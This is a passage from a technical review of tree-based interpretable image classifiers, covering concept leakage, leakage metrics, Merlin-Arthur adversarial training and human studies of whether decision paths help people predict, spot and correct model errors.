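Using the largest patch instead of the whole picture lowers concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29. Much of the class information evidently came from outside the patch, although replacing the network may have changed more than the field of view. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel model on the species as well as the concepts, the probe's accuracy rose to 55.0% and concept accuracy fell to 70.6%. aRDTC also trains on both at once, which creates the same pressure, but its answers still matched the class attributes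 well.

One weakness of occlusion is that a yes-or-no tree must still answer "black wings" or "no black wings" when the wings are hidden, though neither is a good answer. Blurring also makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, which may be enough to change an answer. The comparison with blurring elsewhere is meant to correct for this effect.

Similar tests suit ProtoTree, because its nodes may respond to more than the patches they display. Hoffmann and colleagues questioned this kind of display in 2021. Saralajew and colleagues cite them for the point that deep features don't necessarily match the part of the image they appear to represent.

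One can test a node by blurring the matched patch and leaving the rest of the image intact, then blurring the rest and leaving the patch. If the node's score for a red chest is still 95% after the chest is blurred, the node is responding to something other than the displayed patch. A network restricted to small patches, like the 33-pixel model, would guarantee that the information came from the displayed patch, but the patch could still be in the wrong place, as the head example shows.

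### Changing an answer by hand

A user can easily overrule an answer in a decision tree and see where the path leads. Changing "no stripes" to "stripes" for the white tiger should change the label from "lion" to "tiger". This confirms that the tree module uses the answer, which it has to do, but doesn't show how the image network arrived at "no stripes".

The informative experiment replaces the network's answers with what people see in the photograph. If the answers represent what their labels describe, correcting the wrong ones should improve accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that corrections can reduce accuracy in models with leakage.

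Suppose the network recognises a scarlet tanager and answers "black wings", although the wings in this photograph are not black. A user rightly corrects the answer to "no black wings", and the tree changes its label from "scarlet tanager", which was correct, to "summer tanager". This happens because the tree had learned to treat "black wings" as a sign of the species, while the user took it as a description of the wings.

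This experiment also needs answers for each image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the usual criterion, which is whether the predicted label becomes more accurate as people supply more of the true concepts. On CUB, the "true" concepts are usually per-class labels, and each species has a unique full set. Supplying the full set therefore identifies the species, so a model could pass even if it never used the part of the image that a concept describes, such as the wing.

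### Putting a number on leakage

Recent work measures leakage with mutual information, the quantity that information pursuit uses to choose questions. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's answer and Y the class. Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

which means that the answer carries more information about the class than the concept itself does. The second form, inter-concept leakage, is the same comparison with another concept in place of the class. It would occur if the answer about wings revealed more about the beak than real wings do.

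For example, suppose a dataset has equal numbers of tiger, zebra, lion and horse photographs, and stripes are visible in 80% of the tiger and zebra photographs. A network that recognises the animal and then looks up whether that animal has stripes answers "yes" for every tiger and zebra photograph, including the 20% where no stripes are visible.

| | Per-class labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
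| Information about the class in the true concept | 1.00 bit | 0.61 bits |
| Information about the class in the looked-up answer | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Task leakage | 0 | 0.39 bits |

The measure detects no leakage when labels are assigned per class, because the class then determines the concept completely. The concept already carries as much information about the class as any yes-or-no answer with the same share of yeses can. A leakage score near zero for a hard tree trained on AWA2 or CUB attributes is therefore reassuring only if it is based on per-image labels.

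*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. This measure has the same limitation, because if every species has a unique list of attributes, the best possible accuracy is 100% and no model can exceed it.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) averages both forms of leakage over all concepts and reports the results for four designs. For task leakage, a standard concept bottleneck model scores 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic variant 0.108. The fourth design, an energy-based model, scores only 0.002, but the paper attributes this to the model predicting the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low score can therefore also mean that the concepts are irrelevant to the decision. The scores come from one training run per design.

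Averaging over single concepts can also miss information that is spread across several answers. A probe on all the answers together will detect it, so there is reason to report both measures. The probe can be a tree, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) have proposed using trees to inspect leakage. One such check fits a tree to the rounded answers, then tests whether the unrounded scores can further separate the classes within a leaf. If they can, a classifier with soft splits may be relying on differences that its printed path does not show.

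None of these measures applies to free features, which have no name for the information to exceed.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and even necessary. If a list of concepts lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. He shows that models can use information beyond the list and still respond well to corrections, if training also minimises the label error when all the concepts are set to their true values. He accepts that a user cannot fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but points out that an incomplete list prevents this anyway.

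The argument is stronger for models that store a list of numbers per concept than for trees, because a list can hold both the concept and extra information. A yes-or-no answer holds only one bit, so any extra information about reptiles displaces some of the information about its own concept. For a tree with an incomplete list of questions, it would be more honest to add a few free features and mark them as unnamed.

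### Training against an adversary

These tests all examine a finished model. Wäldchen and colleagues introduced Merlin-Arthur classifiers, which instead try to prevent uninformative explanations during training. *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, Turan's 2023 doctoral proposal, describes their two networks. Merlin selects a small part of the picture, and Arthur names the class from that part alone.

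Two cooperating networks can classify images accurately using features that are unrelated to the class. Suppose the task is to tell boats from islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. If Merlin showed a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, Arthur would soon be right every time, even though sea and sky are equally common in both classes. The choice of patch would encode the class, as the bits do in the class code.

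The remedy is a third network, Morgana, which also selects parts of the picture but is trained to make Arthur give the wrong class. For example, Morgana selects the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur can avoid this error by answering "don't know" when shown only sea or sky. Merlin then has to select something that Morgana can't find in pictures of the other class, such as a hull for a boat or a beach for an island.

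Completeness is the share of pictures for which Merlin gets Arthur to name the right class. Soundness is one minus the share for which Morgana gets him to name a particular wrong class, in the worst case. With the sea-and-sky code, completeness is 100% and soundness is 0%. Under certain assumptions, if both are high, the selected parts are guaranteed to be informative about the class.

The guarantee depends on Morgana being able to show only what is in the picture, a restriction that RDTC's free features lack. If an adversary could send Arthur any four bits, it would send the code for "ship" with every picture of a dog, and no classifier could prevent the error. An alternative is to fix the image network's answers and let Morgana choose which of them Arthur sees. But if the network has looked up all the answers from the class, any selection she makes will point to that class, so soundness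 would be high even though the answers did not come from the evidence described by their labels.

The method therefore protects against cheating in the choice of evidence, but not in the answers. It would fit IUAV-IP best of the classifiers described earlier, because IUAV-IP's choice of question can itself carry information about the class.

As of 2023, the researchers had checked the guarantee numerically only on MNIST and a table of census data, where they could compute the mutual information for comparison. They also had preliminary results on photographs of house numbers, where the method picked out the digit "1". Training two networks against each other tends to be unstable, and Turan lists this as an obstacle to using the method on harder images. If Morgana is poorly trained, she will miss ways to mislead Arthur, so the measured soundness will be too high and the classifier will look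 more trustworthy than it is.

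## Testing what people can do with the decision path

A decision path can match the tree exactly and still be useless to the person reading it. It might help a reader predict which label the model will give a picture, spot a wrong label, find the decision that caused an error, or correct the model. These are separate skills. For example, someone who has noticed that a model calls every bird over water a gull can predict its mistakes without being able to correct them.

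Alaniz and colleagues ran a human study of aRDTC and Wan and colleagues ran three of neural-backed trees. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested ProtoTree and three methods without a tree. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, tested decision trees on tables of numbers instead of images. The studies cover different parts of the list:

| Study | Predicting the output | Spotting a wrong label | Finding the decision at fault | Correcting the model |
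|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaniz and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
| Wan and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| Kim and colleagues | in part | yes | in part | no |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |

### Attributes that fit the picture

In the aRDTC study, raters saw a CUB photograph and two sets of three attributes, each set from a different model. They picked the set that fitted the bird better or called the two equal. The study used 600 test images, 200 for each pair of models. Alaniz and colleagues do not state how many people took part.

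| Models compared | First preferred | Second preferred | Judged equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| aRDTC and linear attribute model | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Plain attribute tree and linear attribute model | 46.5% | 21% | 32.5% |
| aRDTC and plain attribute tree | 29% | 26.5% | 44.5% |

aRDTC beat the plain tree on 58 images and lost on 53, which could easily be chance. Its lead over the linear model is much too large for that, but the plain tree has nearly the same lead, so aRDTC's particular design does not explain it. Alaniz and colleagues suggest that trees put more weight on a few attributes they select early.

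How the study chose attributes may also have helped the trees. For aRDTC, it chose the three that changed the class probability most, but for the linear model it chose the three with the largest weights for the predicted class. A large weight means the attribute counts towards that class in general, even if the network did not detect it in the photograph. Multiplying each weight by the network's prediction for that attribute in the photograph would have been fairer.

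The raters weren't shown the path or the model's label, so the study measures whether the attributes fit the image, not whether people understand the model. Someone who agrees that a bird has a black beak has not learned how the model uses that fact. A network that recognised the species and then looked up its attributes would also do well. A question in *ProDG* (2026), which explains image classifiers with generated prototypes, has the same limitation. Participants chose which of two explanations matched a picture, one based on the classes the network favoured and the other on random classes. They did better than chance on ImageNet, but an explanation based on random classes is often easy to reject.

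### Predicting the model's output

*VisionLogic* (2025) uses a design that would suit trees well. People study pictures together with explanations and the model's predictions, then predict the model's output for new pictures shown without either. A control group gets no explanations. This control is essential because anyone who recognises a dog can usually predict, without an explanation, that an accurate classifier will label it "dog".

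Kim and colleagues came closest to such a test for ProtoTree. They recruited 50 people online for each task. Participants saw all but the last two of the model's decisions about a bird, then made those two themselves by judging whether each patch was present. Their answers led to one of four species. The model had classified all these pictures correctly, so choosing the right species meant reaching the same leaf as the model.

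People gave the model's answers to both questions 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If they were equally good at both questions and their errors were independent, they gave the model's answer to a single question about 58% of the time. At that rate, someone answering all eight questions on a path would reach the model's leaf about 1% of the time. Even with 95% agreement per question, they would reach it only 66% of the time. The last questions may be unusually hard because they separate similar species, but Nauta and colleagues found the prototypes near the root harder to understand.

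The participants understood decision trees, scoring 86.5% on questions about a simple one. They had difficulty with the patches. Their similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the model's (0.06).

Chen and colleagues removed that difficulty by using numbers such as age and living area. Their 43 participants predicted a neural network's yes-or-no output in three tasks, with 20 cases per task. The trees approximated the network and had at most four levels and 16 leaves. These are the results for the 15 people who could read the tree but not change it:

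| Task | Without the tree in view | With the tree in view |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| High house price | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% | 74.4% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The trees matched their networks in about 97% of cases, so people who followed the tree step by step should have scored close to that. But participants often predicted something else, even with a small, readable tree in front of them. One objected that more bedrooms led to a low price when "logically it should be high". Chen and colleagues had also deliberately given everyone guideline rules that conflicted with the model, which probably made the tree harder to accept.

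### Spotting a wrong label

Wan and colleagues showed people three CIFAR-10 pictures and asked which one the model had misclassified. One version of the survey showed the neural-backed tree's path with a probability at each step, such as "Animal (90%)" and then "Mammal (95%)", but not the final label. The other showed class probabilities and saliency maps. People found the error in 237 of 600 responses with the path and in 87 of 600 with the maps.

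Wan and colleagues describe the path result as nearly three times better than the saliency result, but guessing would find about 200 of the 600 errors. The path result is therefore only 6 percentage points better than guessing, and the saliency result is far worse than guessing. They explain that a saliency map usually highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong, which would explain a result close to guessing but not one far below it. The survey also put the path at a disadvantage by leaving out the last decision, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur. If people could only guess in those cases, they found about 43% of the other errors, compared with 33% for guessing.

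In another survey, people named the object in a severely blurred picture. They were right 163 times out of 600 without help, and 255 times when they saw the predictions of a neural-backed tree and a softmax network. The tree's prediction came with its path and the softmax network's with a saliency map. The two models always disagreed. Each was right in 30% of the examples, and both were wrong in the remaining 40%.

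People agreed with the tree 312 times and with the softmax network 167 times. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust, but the two models were equally accurate, so there was no reason to favour the tree. People did show some judgement, since 255 of their answers were correct. If they had followed the models regardless of whether the models were right, about 144 of the 479 answers that agreed with a model would have been correct. They would then have needed 111 correct answers out of the 119 that disagreed with both models, which is unlikely with such blurred pictures. The survey had no group that saw only the two labels, so it cannot show whether the path helped people or whether a suggested label made the blurred shape easier to recognise.

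In the third survey, people were shown pictures that both models had given the same label and asked which explanation they trusted. Of the 374 people who chose one, 65.9% chose the tree. That figure rose to 73.5% when the shared label was wrong and trust was therefore misplaced.

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with ProtoTree. Participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether it was right. They accepted 66.0% of the correct predictions and 62.8% of the incorrect ones. Participants did better with ProtoPNet, which has no tree, accepting 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones.

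*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these tasks, arguing that people differ too much when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale and that the study hid the models' similarity scores. The first objection applies less to a second version of the ProtoTree task, in which participants only had to pick the first step they disagreed with. They scored 52.8%, statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

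Participants in *HIVE* still valued the explanations. Across all the methods, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. aRDTC loses 1.1 points of accuracy on CUB, so most of them would presumably accept that loss. But if an explanation does not help people detect errors, their willingness to give up accuracy for it is a poor measure of its worth.

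### Finding the decision at fault

A decision path should be most useful once someone knows that the label is wrong. In the kingfisher example from Alaniz and colleagues, the first four answers fit a green kingfisher. The fifth, "no black wings", turns the path towards the belted kingfisher, a close relative that lacks black wings.

Unlike the output of a softmax classifier, the decision path shows which yes-or-no answer decided the label. The class probabilities at each branch support this, because they change sharply at that answer.

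But the path does not show why the image network answered "no", because the five answers would be the same under any of three explanations. The black wings are not visible in the photograph, so the network may have detected no black on the wings. In that case, it needs a way to answer "cannot tell", or a question about another part of the bird. It may instead have classified the whole bird as a belted kingfisher and given the answer that is correct for that species, which is a form of leakage. If so, more training photographs of the two species might help. Or it may have been trained on too few photographs of birds in flight to recognise a wing in that position.

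Checking the answers against the picture would not reveal the error either. A careful user would see no black wings and have no reason to reject that step. The answer is wrong only about the species, so only a user who already knows the species could notice the error, and that user would not need the classifier.

None of the studies tested whether people can find the deciding answer. Kim and colleagues asked participants to identify the first step they disagreed with, but the 50% chance level implies that the researchers scored whether participants judged the prediction correctly, not whether they chose the right step.

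A program could do much of this work for developers. aRDTC computes all its answers before the first question, so the program could take a misclassified picture, reverse the answers on its path one at a time, and record which reversals produce the right label. It would sometimes find several such reversals, or none.

Wan and colleagues also check automatically for paths on which one decision is much less certain than the rest. In one picture of two animals, the decision between the two classes had a probability of 30% to 50%, while all the others were above 96%. Half of the ImageNet pictures with the greatest contrast in certainty contained two objects, either of which could have given the picture its label. In such cases, the dataset's label may be at fault rather than the classifier.

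Tests on unfamiliar pictures can provide clues about the reasons for a node's decisions. Wan and colleagues ran photographs of seashores through a tree trained on CIFAR-10, which has no seashore class. The tree put 88% of them in a group of vehicles with blue backgrounds, so its decisions evidently depend on water as well as on ships, which the path for a single ship picture would not have shown.

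### Correcting the model

Chen and colleagues let two other groups of 14 people edit the tree, and the system then converted the edited rules into a new neural network. One group edited by hand, and the other could ask the system for improvements. With the tree in view, both groups predicted the output correctly in about 88% to 94% of cases, far more often than people who could only read the tree.

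They were predicting a model built from rules they had written themselves, however. This is a reason to let people edit, but it does not show that editing helps them understand a model someone else has trained. Nor did the edits make the model better in every respect:

| Group | Accuracy on the original model's kind of data | Accuracy on data that fit the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
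| Edited by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edited with suggestions | 69.9% | 75.7% |

People brought the model closer to the guidelines they had received but made it worse on the cases it was originally good at. The automatic suggestions recovered about half of that loss and cut the average editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes.

Editing an image classifier's tree would leave the image network unchanged. A user could remove the question about black wings from the kingfishers' path, but the tree would then need another way to separate the two species, and the network would still misread wings everywhere else. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) has people correct the features rather than the tree. Participants decide whether a prototype mixes two concepts. If it does, they sort its patches into two groups, then judge whether the two new prototypes are more consistent than the old one. This could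 make a node easier to understand, but it does not directly address a wrong decision on a particular path.

### Short paths through large trees

Each time the number of classes doubles, the shortest possible paths grow by only about one decision, but the tree doubles in size. For ImageNet, the best tree uses about 10 decisions per picture but has 999 decision nodes. A reader can therefore follow one path easily and still know very little about the tree.

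Even one path can be too long for people to follow. In pilot studies, Kim and colleagues found that ProtoTree's 511 nodes and up to ten steps overwhelmed people, so they had participants make only the last two decisions. Even after pruning, a path averages 8.3 decisions, and the reader must compare two image patches at each one. aRDTC's attributes are quicker to read, but classifying a bird may take up to 32 questions.

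A user can find the answer that decided a particular label by reading one path, but needs to see more of the tree to correct the model, because changing a node affects every picture that passes through it. In aRDTC the effect can spread further, because the tree uses the same attribute at several nodes. Retraining the network's answer about black wings to correct the kingfisher's label could change the labels of birds in other parts of the tree.

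The editing results come from trees with at most 16 leaves, fewer than the number of classes in AWA2 or CUB. For larger models, Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the model into parts that people can edit separately. Someone interested in kingfishers could then read only the branch that tells kingfisher species apart and the path leading to it. This works best if each species has a single leaf. aRDTC can reach the same species by several paths, so some kingfisher images may end up in a branch that this person has not read.
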